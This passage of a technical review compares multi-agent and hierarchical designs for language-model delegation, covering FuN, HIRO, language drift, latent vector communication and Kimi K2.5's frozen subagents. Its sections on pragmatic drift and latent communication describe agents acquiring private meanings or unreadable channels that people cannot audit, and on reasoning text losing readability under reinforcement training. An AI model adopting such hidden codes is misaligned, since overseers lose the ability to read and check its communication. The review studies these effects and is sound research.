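How much delegation helps depends heavily on where the work is split. An agent researching Asian markets needs little information from one researching European markets, so the two can work separately. Planning, writing and testing the same piece of software share too much context to divide this way. When Anthropic tried separate agents for planning, implementing, testing and reviewing, the agents spent more tokens on coordination than on the work.

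### Comparisons with a single agent

A system that uses several times as many tokens may do better only because it does more work. Researchers have to hold the amount of work constant to find out whether dividing the work helps.

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, begin with a theoretical argument that it shouldn't. Let $Y$ be the correct answer, $C$ everything in a single agent's context, and $M$ a message that one agent writes to another on the basis of $C$. Then

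$$I(Y;C) \geq I(Y;M)$$

where $I(Y;C)$ measures how much information $C$ carries about the answer. This is the data processing inequality: a summary can lose information about the answer but can't add any. A perfect reasoner with the full context could always write the message itself and then answer from that, so it can't do worse than a reasoner that has only the message.

Real models are not perfect reasoners, as Tran and Kiela stress, and may use a long context badly. The argument also assumes that everything in the message was already available to the single agent, so it doesn't cover a subagent that reads fifty documents that wouldn't fit in the orchestrator's context.

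The experiment tested four models from the Qwen, DeepSeek and Gemini families on questions that require chaining several facts together. A single agent and five multi-agent designs got the same budget of reasoning tokens. With 1,000 tokens, the single agent averaged 41.8% correct. The best multi-agent design, in which two agents debate, averaged 38.8%, and one in which a planner splits the question into steps for successive workers averaged 37.9%. With 10,000 tokens, the single agent averaged 42.6% and the best multi-agent average was 42.3%. Multi-agent designs had the better average only at 100 tokens, which is too few for useful reasoning.

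Tran and Kiela also tested one Qwen model with deliberately damaged context. When they replaced 30% of the tokens with random ones, the single agent still outperformed the planner-and-workers design. At 70%, it did clearly worse. When they instead added irrelevant sentences on similar topics, the single agent kept its lead, though a smaller one. This test is the closest match to Anthropic's worry about irrelevant text, so the result is mild evidence against that worry. But a real agent can accumulate far more irrelevant text than a few sentences.

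On one set of questions, with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the single agent was right and the planner-and-workers design was wrong in 124 cases, and the reverse was true in 72. In the 124 cases, the workers' reasoning drifted from the question and covered nearly twice as many people, places and other entities as the single agent's. In 23 of them, the workers' reasoning contained the correct answer, but the final response left it out. No model was being trained during these runs, so training can't explain the drift.

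Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared designs on tasks that require tools and many steps. They ran 260 combinations of model, design and benchmark, with the same tools and prompts throughout and the same maximum number of reasoning rounds in total, so that each member of a team got fewer rounds than an agent working alone. One of their four multi-agent designs has an orchestrator that divides the work and combines the results. It produced these changes relative to a single agent, averaged over the models:

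| Benchmark | Task | Success with one agent | Relative change with an orchestrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Entry-level financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding information across websites | 31.8% | +0.2% |
| Workbench | Common office tasks | 62.9% | −1.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing reported software problems | 52.2% | −3.1% |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line tasks | 34.4% | −19.2% |
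| PlanCraft | Crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8% | −50.3% |

Across all the multi-agent designs and benchmarks, the average change was −0.3%, which hides both the large gain and the large loss.

The run records show where the difference comes from. To craft a diorite wall in PlanCraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the diorite to the crafting grid and crafted the wall. When an orchestrator divided the work, it assigned the recipe lookup, an inventory check and the crafting to three different agents, although the lookup was instant and every agent could already see the inventory. In Finance Agent, three agents could work without waiting for one another: one studied news and regulation, another read company filings, and a third assessed the effect on operations.

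Kim and colleagues also propose a rule of thumb that adding agents tends to make results worse once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. Their results fit the rule above that threshold, but a score below it doesn't reliably mean that adding agents will help. Of the three benchmarks where the single agent scored under 45%, an orchestrator improved results substantially on one, made almost no difference on another, and made results worse on the third.

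They also estimate how much extra work coordination failures caused, which they describe as errors being "amplified". The factor was 17.2 for agents that worked independently, with no check on their results, and 4.4 for agents with an orchestrator. The proportion of tasks that failed rose much less, by a factor of about 1.1 to 1.3.

The study tested models up to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and each combination attempted only 20 tasks on the software and command-line benchmarks, so the smaller differences may not hold with newer models or more tasks. The loss on PlanCraft is too large to dismiss for these reasons. For tasks like PlanCraft, the simplest way to prevent drift between agents is to use one agent, which loses nothing. For the financial research, using one agent would give up most of the benefit of using several.

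### Two language-model agents built like HRL systems

Some language-model agents use two levels for the same reason HRL does, to make learning easier. *HiPER* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains a single model to write, on every turn, whether to keep or switch its subgoal, the subgoal itself, and the next action. In ALFWorld, a text-based household simulation, the task might be to clean a cup and put it in a cabinet, with "find the cup" as the first subgoal. Because the planner and the executor are successive parts of one output, this arrangement does not protect the context.

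What the two levels change is how the model learns from success. For each choice of subgoal, HiPER calculates

$$\delta_k = \tilde{r}_k + \tilde{\gamma}_k V(s_{b_{k+1}}) - V(s_{b_k})$$

Here $b_k$ is the turn on which subgoal $k$ begins, and $\tilde{r}_k$ is the task reward earned while that subgoal lasts. $V$ is the expected return when the model is about to choose a subgoal, and $\tilde{\gamma}_k$ discounts for the time the subgoal took. The choice of subgoal gets credit if the reward earned during it plus the discounted expected return at its end is greater than the expected return at its start. The calculation also passes some credit back from later subgoals. Actions get credit turn by turn in a similar way, and HiPER evaluates the last action under a subgoal using the expected return at the start of the next one.

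An action therefore gets credit only if it improves the prospects for the whole task, even when it completes the subgoal. This is the opposite of Dayan and Hinton's reward hiding.

PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, reached 68.2% success on ALFWorld with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. Adding HiPER's three-part format raised this to 81.3%, and the full method, which also divides credit by subgoal, reached 95.3%. The gains over other algorithms were smaller. The strongest competitor, GiGPO, reached 91.1% with the same format, and the format made little difference to another algorithm, GRPO. Before training, the format cut success from 8.3% to 2.9%, so the benefit appeared only through learning, as in the ant experiments. With a 7-billion-parameter model, HiPER passed 80% after about 50 training steps, while PPO and GRPO needed about 140.

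*Multi²* (Park and Kwon, 2026) separates the levels more. Its planner and executor share a base model but have separate adapters. The planner learns by imitating subgoals extracted from recorded attempts by GPT-4 Turbo. The executor learns by reinforcement, first from recordings and then from its own attempts, while the planner stays frozen. The executor sees the current subgoal and observation but not the overall task, and it decides when the subgoal is complete. In ALFWorld, its training includes a reward of 1 for each completed subgoal, much like the intrinsic reward in HRL. In ScienceWorld, a text simulation of simple experiments, its training uses the environment's progress score.

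With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, Multi² scored 67.6% on familiar kinds of ScienceWorld task, compared with 25.8% for a single-level agent trained with GRPO. On familiar kinds of ALFWorld task, the scores were 57.9% and 8.6%. The ALFWorld gap looks too large, because Peng and colleagues got 71.1% there from GRPO with a much smaller model. The setups differ, but this suggests that Park and Kwon's single-level agent was a weak baseline. Their ScienceWorld comparison of Multi² with a single-level version of itself is better evidence, and the hierarchical version had a clearly higher median score there too.

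Park and Kwon got their worst results when they swapped the training methods, so that the planner learned by reinforcement and the executor by imitation. *Planner Matters!* reported the best results from training only the planner by reinforcement. Which level should learn from rewards therefore seems to depend on the task and setup. Results on sharing weights also conflict. Multi² did worse when both roles shared an adapter, and HIRO did worse when both levels shared a network. But HiPER shares all its weights between planning and acting, and it outperformed every single-level method it was tested against.

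## How instructions get their meaning and how training can change it

A hierarchy works only if the lower level responds to a goal in roughly the way the upper level needs, whichever level is learning. HIRO's goals are coordinates, so their meaning is fixed before training begins. FuN's goals have no meaning at first, and the meaning they acquire depends on training.

A written instruction starts out more like one of HIRO's goals, because "use only these release notes" already had a meaning before anyone trained an orchestrator. Unlike the coordinates in a HIRO goal, however, the words in an instruction can change meaning during training.

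### How FuN's goals acquire a meaning

Vezhnevets and colleagues did not let the worker's gradients reach the manager, because the goals would then have been "just internal latent variables of the model". Such a goal might help the system play well, but only as a signal that worked with that particular worker's weights.

A goal gets its meaning from the manager's update and the worker's intrinsic reward, which both compare the goal with the movement that followed it. Blocking those gradients would not be enough by itself. The manager's own weights produce the space in which the system measures movement, so training could have improved the manager's score by changing the space until every movement seemed to match its goals. To prevent this, the manager's update treats the measured positions as fixed.

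Vezhnevets and colleagues tested what the goals had come to mean by recording some during the submarine game *Seaquest*, then giving the worker a single one for a whole episode. Different goals sent the submarine to different parts of the screen, and one made it swim up for air. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, two of the learned goals corresponded to the ladder and the key, which earlier researchers had picked by hand as subgoals. So a learned signal can acquire a meaning that people recognise, but discovering that meaning takes an experiment.

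The evidence that blocking the gradient matters is weaker than it looks. The version of FuN without the block, which did significantly worse, also lacked the intrinsic reward, so its worker had no particular reason to follow a goal even if the goal meant something. The experiment can't separate the two changes. Another version kept the rest of FuN but used goals that named positions in the learned space instead of directions, and it also did significantly worse. A goal can evidently have a definite meaning and still be hard to follow. (Withholding the task reward from the worker did less damage than any of these changes.)

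### HIRO with FuN's parts

Nachum and colleagues rebuilt three components of FuN and put them into HIRO, first one at a time and then together. One of the three was the learned goal space that failed on the ant tasks. The table gives the success rate of the best policy found in 10 million steps, averaged over ten runs.

| Version of HIRO | Ant Maze | Ant Push | Ant Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, with goals in the robot's coordinates | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.66 |
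| With a learned goal space | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| With a manager update like FuN's | 0.00 | 0.56 | 0.01 |
| With reward for direction instead of distance | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| With all three changes | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The learned goal space hurt performance most consistently, which fits the idea that a worker learns faster when its goals mean something from the start. But the other two changes left the goals in plain coordinates and still ruined performance on most tasks, so HIRO may just work badly with parts designed for another system. The rebuilt version also left out FuN's special memory network, because the ant's observations already contain everything relevant. The table is therefore good evidence about which design choices HIRO depends on, but weaker evidence about FuN.

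A pretrained model can follow written instructions from the start, but further training might change how it interprets them. Researchers tested this directly between 2019 and 2021.

### The translation game

*Language drift* is the loss of ordinary grammar or meaning in messages whose sender is trained only on task success. Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019), in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, designed a game that makes it easy to measure. One model, the sender, translates a French sentence into English. Another, the receiver, sees only the English and translates it into German. Both start as working translators, and then they train together. The sender's reward is

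$$R = \log p_B(\text{German} \mid \text{English message})$$

where $p_B$ is the probability that the receiver gives to the correct German sentence. The receiver learns to predict that sentence from whatever the sender writes. Nothing in the reward requires the message to be English.

Since the dataset has the correct sentence in all three languages, Lee and colleagues could score both the English and the German translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100. A fall in the English score indicates drift, and the German score measures success at the task.

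| Training | English BLEU | German BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original translators | 27.18 | 16.30 |
| Receiver only | 27.18 | 22.37 |
| Both, with the task reward alone | 12.38 | 24.51 |
| Both, with a reward for fluency | 21.63 to 25.05 | 26.88 to 27.67 |
| Both, with rewards for fluency and for matching an image | 23.65 to 26.24 | 27.82 to 28.08 |

With the task reward alone, the German score rose by about 8 points while the English score fell by about 15. For a French sentence about an old man in a black jacket, the sender wrote "a old teaching black watching on the table", then repeated "table" several more times. The receiver still produced the German for "an older man". One pair of models came to use "punk" for "child", although nothing in the training data connected the two words. "Punk" appeared in 15 of the 35 test sentences where the human translation had "child".

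To correct this, Lee and colleagues also rewarded the sender for writing good English, measured by the message's log-probability under a separate language model. This is high for ordinary sentences and low for strings like the one above. But the language model scores the message without the French, so a fluent sentence about something else scores just as well. They illustrate the danger with an imaginary sender that writes "democracy is a political system" to mean two elephants and a lion. In their experiment, the jacket sentence became nearly grammatical but lost the word "black".

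Every sentence in the dataset describes a photograph, so to tie the message to its subject, the researchers gave the sender extra reward if a separate model could match its English to the right photograph. With both rewards, the sender wrote "an old man in a black jacket looking on the table", and the researchers found no more cases like "punk".

The photographs added only 1 to 2 points of English BLEU to what the fluency reward had already recovered, and without the fluency reward they raised the score only from 12.38 to 14.20. The fluency reward couldn't guarantee that meaning would be preserved, but in practice it preserved a good deal of it, presumably because the sender started from correct translations and training gave it no incentive to switch to an unrelated fluent sentence.

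### Relearning from one's own messages

*Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* (Lu, Singhal and colleagues, 2020) used the same game but trained the sender differently. When calculating gradients, its method treated each word the sender chose as a smooth blend of words, so the receiver's errors could directly adjust the sender. FuN's designers blocked this kind of gradient. The German score rose by 11.3 points and the English score fell by 10.2.

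In Lee and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the sender learned only from a reward, and no gradient came back through the message, but the English still deteriorated. Blocking gradients is therefore not enough to preserve a message's meaning. FuN also rewards its worker for moving in the direction of the goal, but the translation game had no such rule until Lee and colleagues added the photographs.

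The remedy that Lu and colleagues propose needs no photographs or extra text. It repeats a cycle:

1. Copy the current sender and receiver, and train the copies together on the task for a limited time.
2. Have the copied sender write messages for many sentences.
3. Train the original sender briefly to imitate those messages.
4. Train the original receiver to work with the updated sender.

The idea is that the original sender, imitating for only a short period, picks up regular habits more easily than oddities, so it learns what helped with the task and misses much of the new jargon. The German score rose by 12.6 points and the English score did not fall. The messages also became 11% more predictable to a language model, a measure of grammar. A program's success at finding the right picture among 20 candidates, a measure of meaning, stayed about the same.

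The protection lasted only as long as the cycle continued, because joint training still pushed the agents towards a private code. When Lu and colleagues stopped the cycle after 20,000, 40,000 or 60,000 steps and went back to ordinary joint training, the English score began to fall sharply while the task score kept rising.

### Private meanings in correct English

A person reading the messages would notice "old teaching", but some drift is much harder to notice. In *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020) studied a game in which a speaker describes one of two similar pictures and a listener must pick it out. They distinguish three kinds of drift. *Structural* drift damages grammar. In *semantic* drift, the message no longer describes the picture. In *pragmatic* drift, a human and the trained listener draw different conclusions from the same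 message.

To isolate pragmatic drift, one experiment let the speaker choose only among captions that people had written for the target picture, so its messages were always fluent and true. When training changed only how the speaker chose, human listeners picked the right picture 92% of the time and the trained listener 88%. When training also changed the networks through which both agents processed the pictures, the trained listener's accuracy rose to 96% and the humans' fell to 88%.

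In one round the speaker chose "Mike has a hat", which was true of both pictures, so a human could only guess. The trained listener picked correctly. Lazaridou and colleagues suggest that the agents had attached some extra condition to the sentence, such as a yellow hat or a difference in brightness. This kind of drift is the most troubling for delegation because somebody could read every instruction, find nothing wrong, and still not know what the subagent would do.

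### Instructors, executors and many tasks

The closest experiment to an orchestrator with a subagent is in *Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift* (Jacob, Lewis and Andreas, 2021), which uses hierarchical reinforcement learning with written goals. In a strategy game called MiniRTS, an instructor model picks an English order such as "attack with dragon", and an executor model controls the individual units. Both begin by imitating pairs of human players and then train together on a reward for winning. The instructor can choose only from 500 common human orders, so the orders stay grammatical, but training can change how the executor responds to them.

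The meaning of the instructions did change. The executor sometimes built spearmen when ordered to build swordmen. Spearmen are slightly stronger overall in this game, so an executor that built them instead tended to win more often, and training reinforced the mistake.

Jacob and colleagues explain how a meaning can flip with a much smaller game. The instructor sees a triangle or a square and sends "push red" or "push blue". The executor then presses a button, and the pair wins if it presses red for a triangle or blue for a square. Let $\theta_I$ be the probability that the instructor names the winning button, and $\theta_E$ the probability that the executor presses the button named. If $J$ is the expected reward, training changes the two probabilities according to

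$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta_I} = \theta_E - \frac{1}{2}, \qquad \frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta_E} = \theta_I - \frac{1}{2}$$

Each agent adapts to the other's current habits. Suppose the executor obeys 60% of the time ($\theta_E = 0.6$), but the instructor names the winning button only 30% of the time ($\theta_I = 0.3$). Disobeying then wins more often, so $\theta_E$ falls, and it falls twice as fast as $\theta_I$ rises. Once $\theta_E$ drops below one half, the instructor also wins more often by naming the wrong button. They end up winning every round, with "push red" meaning "push blue". Jacob and colleagues prove that this happens whenever $\theta_I + \theta_E$ starts below 1.

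Now the same executor also plays a second version of the game, which has its own instructor and swaps the winning buttons. If both instructors start with the same habits, their effects on the executor cancel out at first. Meanwhile, because the executor mostly obeys, each instructor learns to name the button it wants pressed. After that, the executor gains by obeying more reliably. The proof covers any executor that starts out obeying more than half the time, but it applies only to these very simple agents.

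In MiniRTS, Jacob and colleagues trained one executor with several instructors, each playing under different rules about which units beat which. For each type of unit, they measured how often an order to build it produced some other type, then added up these proportions. The total was 2.98 for an executor trained under one set of rules and 1.98 for one trained under three. Some of these errors may predate the joint training, so the difference between the totals is more informative than either total.

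The executors also played with an unfamiliar instructor that had been trained only to imitate humans. The executor trained on one version won 48.4% of its games with this instructor, compared with 65.7% with its own. The executor trained on three versions won 60.7%, compared with 76.5%. Training on three versions gave better results with the unfamiliar instructor, but the win rate fell by about the same amount for both executors (17.3 points for the first and 15.8 for the second).

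A subagent that serves many users and handles many kinds of task is in a similar position to the shared executor. If it learned to treat "summarise" as "translate" because that helped with one task, it would fail at others. General-purpose models are therefore probably somewhat less prone to such changes in meaning than a pair trained for a single narrow task.

### Reasoning text in 2026

Those experiments used networks much smaller than modern language models. The most recent study, *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, October 2026), is about reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks a model's final answer and gives a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise. The model writes out its reasoning before answering, but the reward doesn't depend on how that reasoning is worded.

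Sullivan and Koller define the drift of a model $\pi$ as

$$\mathrm{LD}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[D_{KL}\left(P^{(HL)}(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid x)\right)\right]$$

Here $x$ is a question, $P^{(HL)}$ is the distribution of reasoning and answers that humans would write, and $D_{KL}$ measures how badly the model predicts them, with zero meaning that the model's distribution matches the human one. The paper proves that training on answers alone puts no upper limit on $D_{KL}$. Supervised training on example texts does limit it, because a model that drifted too far from $P^{(HL)}$ would predict the examples badly.

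Another of their theorems shows that raising any cap on drift permits a higher expected reward, and they conclude that keeping a model's reasoning readable may reduce performance. This is compatible with the translation game, where the rewards that kept the messages closer to English also raised the German score. The theorem concerns the best model that could exist under a given cap, while actual training may produce a better model with the cap than without it.

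The theorem's definition of drift is also broader than the word suggests. People get some questions wrong, so a model that became almost certain of the right answers would drift by this definition even if it wrote perfect English. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that a change in the answers alone can produce the effect, and argue that it is still language drift. But if the reasoning can stay in ordinary English while the reward rises, the theorem doesn't show that keeping it readable must mean a lower reward.

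The researchers trained three small models, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, on mathematical word problems. To measure readability, they cut off each piece of reasoning at various points and asked other models to guess its final answer without seeing the question. For Llama and Gemma, reasoning from reinforcement learning was harder to follow than reasoning from supervised training, but for Qwen there was almost no difference.

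Their explanation is that Qwen could already solve many of the problems and mostly had to learn to stop after giving an answer, while Llama and Gemma had to learn something new and picked up odd language while learning it. This explanation fits the results, but Qwen differs from the other two in many ways, and the experiment used only one set of problems.

Llama models that started out identical had more trouble following one another's reasoning after separate reinforcement-learning runs than after separate supervised runs, and the same was true of Gemma. Each reinforcement-learning run had drifted in its own direction. This may be the most useful finding for delegation, because it means that copies of the same model may not share a language after separate training.

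If only the final answer is rewarded, an orchestrator's instruction is in much the same position as this reasoning text. But another agent has to act on the instruction, so how far its meaning can drift depends on whether that agent is also being trained.

### Sending vectors instead of words

Some researchers want language-model agents to communicate without words. A language model computes with long lists of numbers, called *hidden states*, and turns them into text one token at a time. *Beyond tokens* (2026), a survey of the field, calls the step from numbers to words and back the "language bottleneck". In *latent communication*, the receiving model takes in the sender's internal numbers directly, which may be hidden states or the *key-value cache*, the stored results that a model reuses as it produces each new token.

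Some methods require no training. *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) presents LatentMAS, which uses a fixed linear formula to convert a model's final hidden states into a form it can accept as input. In *StateBridge*, Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) calculate a rotation that aligns the sender's hidden states with the receiver's input space. They avoid a trained converter partly because it would be harder to reuse with another pair of models. *J-Comm* (2026) extends the approach to models with different internal sizes and vocabularies. These vectors get their meaning from the models' original training, as words do, so they avoid FuN's problem of a signal that starts out meaningless, but people can't read them, just as they couldn't read FuN's goals. To learn what a message means, a person would have to try it out on the receiver, as Vezhnevets and colleagues did with the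 submarine.

Training the channel between agents brings back more of the difficulties seen in hierarchical reinforcement learning. *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes Interlat, in which a planner sends its hidden states to an actor that carries out household tasks in ALFWorld. Learning to interpret these vectors from scratch was "unstable", so during training the researchers replaced varying proportions of the message with the plan's words. Even so, for about the first 2,200 steps, the actor behaved the same whether the vectors came from its own task or an unrelated one. HIRO's worker may have had the same difficulty interpreting goals from a learned space.

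To make the actor use the vectors, Du and colleagues rewarded it for responding differently to the right ones and the wrong ones. The actor could also earn this reward by producing odd words that did nothing for the task, so they added a penalty for straying too far from what it would do if it read the plan in English. The written plan served as an anchor, similar to the photographs in Lee and colleagues' work.

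With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model as the actor, Interlat succeeded on 70.5% of tasks of familiar kinds, compared with 64.3% when the actor received the plan as text and 61.4% when it received vectors from another task. An actor trained in the usual way on written plans reached 67.1%, and this simpler method did better than Interlat on a set of mathematics problems. The vectors carry usable information, but they have only a small advantage over written plans when the actor is trained well on those plans.

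Du and colleagues then froze the actor and trained a new sender to compress its message to as few as eight vectors. The sender learned from gradients that ran back through the actor, and these alone would not prevent its messages from becoming whatever suited that one actor. The researchers also added terms to the training objective to keep the compressed message's effect close to the full message's, including one meant to prevent "representational drift".

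*Learning to Communicate* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the design that Vezhnevets and colleagues rejected. Yu, Liu and colleagues consider it a defect of text that gradients can't pass through it between agents. In their system, DiffMAS, each agent adds to a shared key-value cache, and the last one writes the answer. According to their equations, gradients run back through every agent, but their diagram shows training only for the last one. If the diagram is right, the earlier agents don't learn to send anything new, and the last one only learns to make better use of what they send.

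On the 2024 AIME mathematics competition, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 50.0% alone, 50.0% in a team that communicated by text, 56.7% with LatentMAS and 76.7% with DiffMAS. The comparison favours DiffMAS because it trained on sample problems, unlike the single model and the text team. Another method, trained on general instruction data to combine caches, scored zero on the same competition. A trained channel may work only for the kind of material it was trained on.

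These systems mostly connect a planner to an actor, or link a short chain of agents, on problems that fit in a single context. Vectors can also carry reports from a subagent up to its orchestrator. *Exploring Collaboration between a language and a non-language agent* (2026) trains an orchestrator to read the internal state of a specialised subagent that doesn't use language, because describing that state in words loses detail at every exchange. The motive is reasonable, since text does lose content as agents rewrite it. But a private vector code would give up the main protection of written instructions, which is that other models and people can read them.

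### Where training can change the meaning

Without training for delegation, the orchestrator and subagent may misunderstand each other, but they don't develop a private code through repeated success, because neither is learning. Their language can still be odd because of earlier training. Sullivan and Koller quote an example of the style users call "Claudish": "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land", which in plain English would be "Only owners can merge". Two copies of the same model may have no trouble with this, but it might confuse a different model or a human.

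Training an orchestrator with frozen subagents brings back a limited form of the problem. A subagent's understanding of English stays fixed, so the orchestrator can't teach it that "punk" means "child", but it can still discover phrases that happen to work on that subagent. Lazaridou and colleagues tested a similar setup by training speakers with a frozen listener. One speaker, fine-tuned on the reward with a penalty for unusual language, succeeded 81% of the time with that listener and 75% with humans. Another, which also kept training on ordinary captions, succeeded 80% and 68% of the time. A third only learned to choose among sentences from a frozen captioning model, and its rates were nearly equal, at 88% and 87%. An orchestrator that chose among several drafts from a frozen model would have similar protection against learning phrases that work only on its subagent.

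The risk is greatest when both levels learn from the success of the whole task, as they did in the translation game. M-GRPO does this with a main agent and a subagent that are separate models trained together. Systems like MATPO do it with one set of weights for both roles, so a change in how the model writes an instruction could come with a matching change in how it reads one. The private meaning would then cause no failures inside the system and might go unnoticed. Such systems are better protected than the translators of 2019, partly because they have much more knowledge of language and usually train on a wider range of tasks. Products that now rely on prompts could also join this group, since Zhang points out that reinforcement learning could train how Claude Code starts and uses subagents.

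Training on varied tasks, keeping some ordinary language in the training, or freezing one side should still help, as in the earlier experiments. *Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* (2026) proposes a more formal check. Agents apply a term to the same set of events, and the protocol certifies the term only if they rarely disagree. The agents then base their decisions only on certified terms and repeat the test later in case the meanings have changed. This cut disagreement between fine-tuned language models by 51%.

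Another test, which takes less work, is to give a trained orchestrator's instructions to a capable model that took no part in the training, as Jacob and colleagues did when they paired executors with unfamiliar instructors. If the new model does much worse than the usual subagent, and the difference isn't due to skill, then the wording of the instructions doesn't convey all of their meaning.

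## What happens when the worker changes while the manager learns

An instruction can keep its meaning but produce a different result as the worker improves. In HIRO, goals are plain coordinates, so "four metres forward" refers to the same place throughout training. A worker that can barely walk won't get there, but after enough practice it will get there easily. What the manager learned about that instruction from the early attempts is then wrong.

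When the worker changes while the manager learns, the same order has different results over time. This is called *non-stationarity*, and it can make the manager choose bad orders even when the worker obeys perfectly.

### How an old record misleads the manager

Suppose a robot moves along a line by at most one metre per step, and the manager gives a new order every four steps. Early in training, the robot is at 0 and the manager orders "move 4". The unskilled worker moves one metre and then stands still, so the robot finishes at 1, which happens to earn a reward. The system records that the robot started at 0, was ordered to "move 4", finished at 1 and earned the reward.

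Once the worker has learned to walk, "move 4" takes the robot to 4, where there is no reward. If the manager now trains on the old record, it learns that "move 4" is a good order at 0, which is no longer true. If the reward had been at 4 instead, the manager would have learned from the record that "move 4" fails, and it might stop giving that order just when the worker had become able to carry it out.

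One way to avoid this is *on-policy* learning, which trains only on fresh experience and discards the rest. It requires a great deal of experience. According to Nachum and colleagues, earlier goal-setting systems such as FuN generally had to learn this way. HIRO is *off-policy*, meaning it stores old records (up to 200,000 for each level) and trains on them repeatedly. This helps it learn the ant tasks from a few million steps, equivalent to a few days of real time, but many of the manager's records come from earlier versions of the worker.

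The worker's own records don't go stale in this way. They show which forces on the joints led to which movements, and that depends on the simulated physics, which stays the same.

### HIRO's repair

Dayan and Hinton's feudal program would have ignored the record above, because the lower level didn't do what it was told. HIRO keeps the record and changes the order in it. The aim is to find an order that would make today's worker do what the old worker did:

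1. Take a stored record, which contains the robot's states, the worker's actions and the task reward over $c$ steps.
2. List ten candidate goals: the original one, the movement that actually took place, and eight random goals scattered around that movement.
3. For each candidate, calculate what today's worker would do in each of the recorded states.
4. Score the candidate by how closely those actions match the recorded ones.
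5. Put the best candidate in the record in place of the original order, and train the manager on the result.

The score is

$$-\frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=t}^{t+c-1}\left\lVert a_i - \mu(s_i, \tilde{g}_i)\right\rVert_2^2$$

where $a_i$ is the recorded action at step $i$, $s_i$ is the recorded state, and $\mu(s_i, \tilde{g}_i)$ is the action that today's worker would choose in that state under the candidate goal $\tilde{g}_i$. (The goal has a step number because HIRO subtracts the ground already covered, as it does when the robot is moving.) Apart from a constant, this is the logarithm of the probability that today's worker would take the recorded actions, given that it adds some random noise to its choices during training.

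In the example, the recorded actions were 1, 0, 0, 0. Suppose the current worker walks at full speed until it reaches its target. Under "move 4" it would choose 1 in all four recorded states, so three actions differ from the recorded ones by 1 and the score is −1.5. Under "move 1" it would choose 1, 0, 0, 0, which matches the record and scores 0. The corrected record therefore has "move 1" as the order, with the same finish and reward, and it describes how the current worker would act under that order.

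The repair is only approximate. If the robot fell over in an early attempt, there may be no goal that would make a skilled worker fall over, so even the best of the ten candidates describes the attempt poorly. Nachum and colleagues also tried keeping the original goals and weighting each record based on how likely the current worker was to repeat the recorded actions. That method is correct on average, but the weights varied so much that it didn't work well in practice.

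### How much the repair matters

HIRO still did quite well when Nachum and colleagues switched the correction off, so it can evidently get by without accounting for non-stationarity on easy tasks. Its performance clearly dropped only on the two harder tasks, where the ant has to push a block aside or push it into a gap and walk across.

They also tried removing the problem at its source. In this version the worker practised on random goals for 2 million steps, then they froze it and trained the manager alone. On Ant Gather, in which the robot collects apples and avoids bombs, this version beat HIRO by a significant margin. Nachum and colleagues take that as a sign that their correction is still imperfect. (The frozen worker had also stopped adding exploratory noise to its actions, which gave the manager a more predictable partner, so staleness may not explain the whole difference.)

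On the harder navigation tasks, freezing the worker made results worse. The paper's explanation is that these tasks need different kinds of movement at different stages. On this account, a worker that keeps learning can adapt to each new part of the environment as the robot reaches it. By contrast, gathering apples needs much the same movement throughout.

SNN4HRL, a second system with a frozen lower level, first learns six varied skills and then trains a manager to choose among them. On the same tasks, its success rate was 2% for block-pushing and zero in the maze and at the gap. These rates were far below HIRO's, even though SNN4HRL trained for 40 million steps in total and HIRO for 10 million. SNN4HRL differs from HIRO in several other ways, so this is weaker evidence against freezing than the experiment within HIRO.

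More practice on arbitrary goals may not solve the problem. In another variant, the worker kept learning alongside the manager but also trained on its old experience relabelled with random goals. This variant improved faster at first but levelled off early. Nachum and colleagues suspect that it was held back by having to learn to satisfy "almost any conceivable goal" in addition to the ones the manager set.

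### Kimi K2.5's frozen subagents

Language-model developers have also frozen the lower level, partly for other reasons. The most detailed account from a large developer is *Kimi K2.5* (2026), a technical report by the Chinese company Moonshot on training a model to run a "swarm" of subagents. This model, the orchestrator, has one tool that creates a subagent with a name and a system prompt, and another that assigns it a task. Only the orchestrator learns. The subagents are copies of the model saved earlier in training, and their weights stay fixed.

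Moonshot gives two reasons for freezing the subagents. The first is *credit assignment*, the problem of working out which decisions deserve credit for a result. If the subagents learned from the final result, training would reinforce any bad work that preceded a correct answer and discourage any good work that preceded a wrong one. The second is that training both levels together tends to be unstable. With frozen subagents, the orchestrator can treat their reports as information from the environment, like search results.

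Stale records, the main problem HIRO addresses, matter much less here because this kind of training keeps generating new attempts with a recent version of the model and doesn't rely on a large store of old ones.

The orchestrator learns from three rewards added together:

$$r_{\text{PARL}}(x,y) = \lambda_1\, r_{\text{parallel}} + \lambda_2\, r_{\text{finish}} + r_{\text{perf}}(x,y)$$

Moonshot calls the method PARL, for parallel-agent reinforcement learning. The last term, $r_{\text{perf}}$, is the task reward, which measures how good the solution $y$ is for the task $x$. The other two terms are temporary aids, weighted by $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$.

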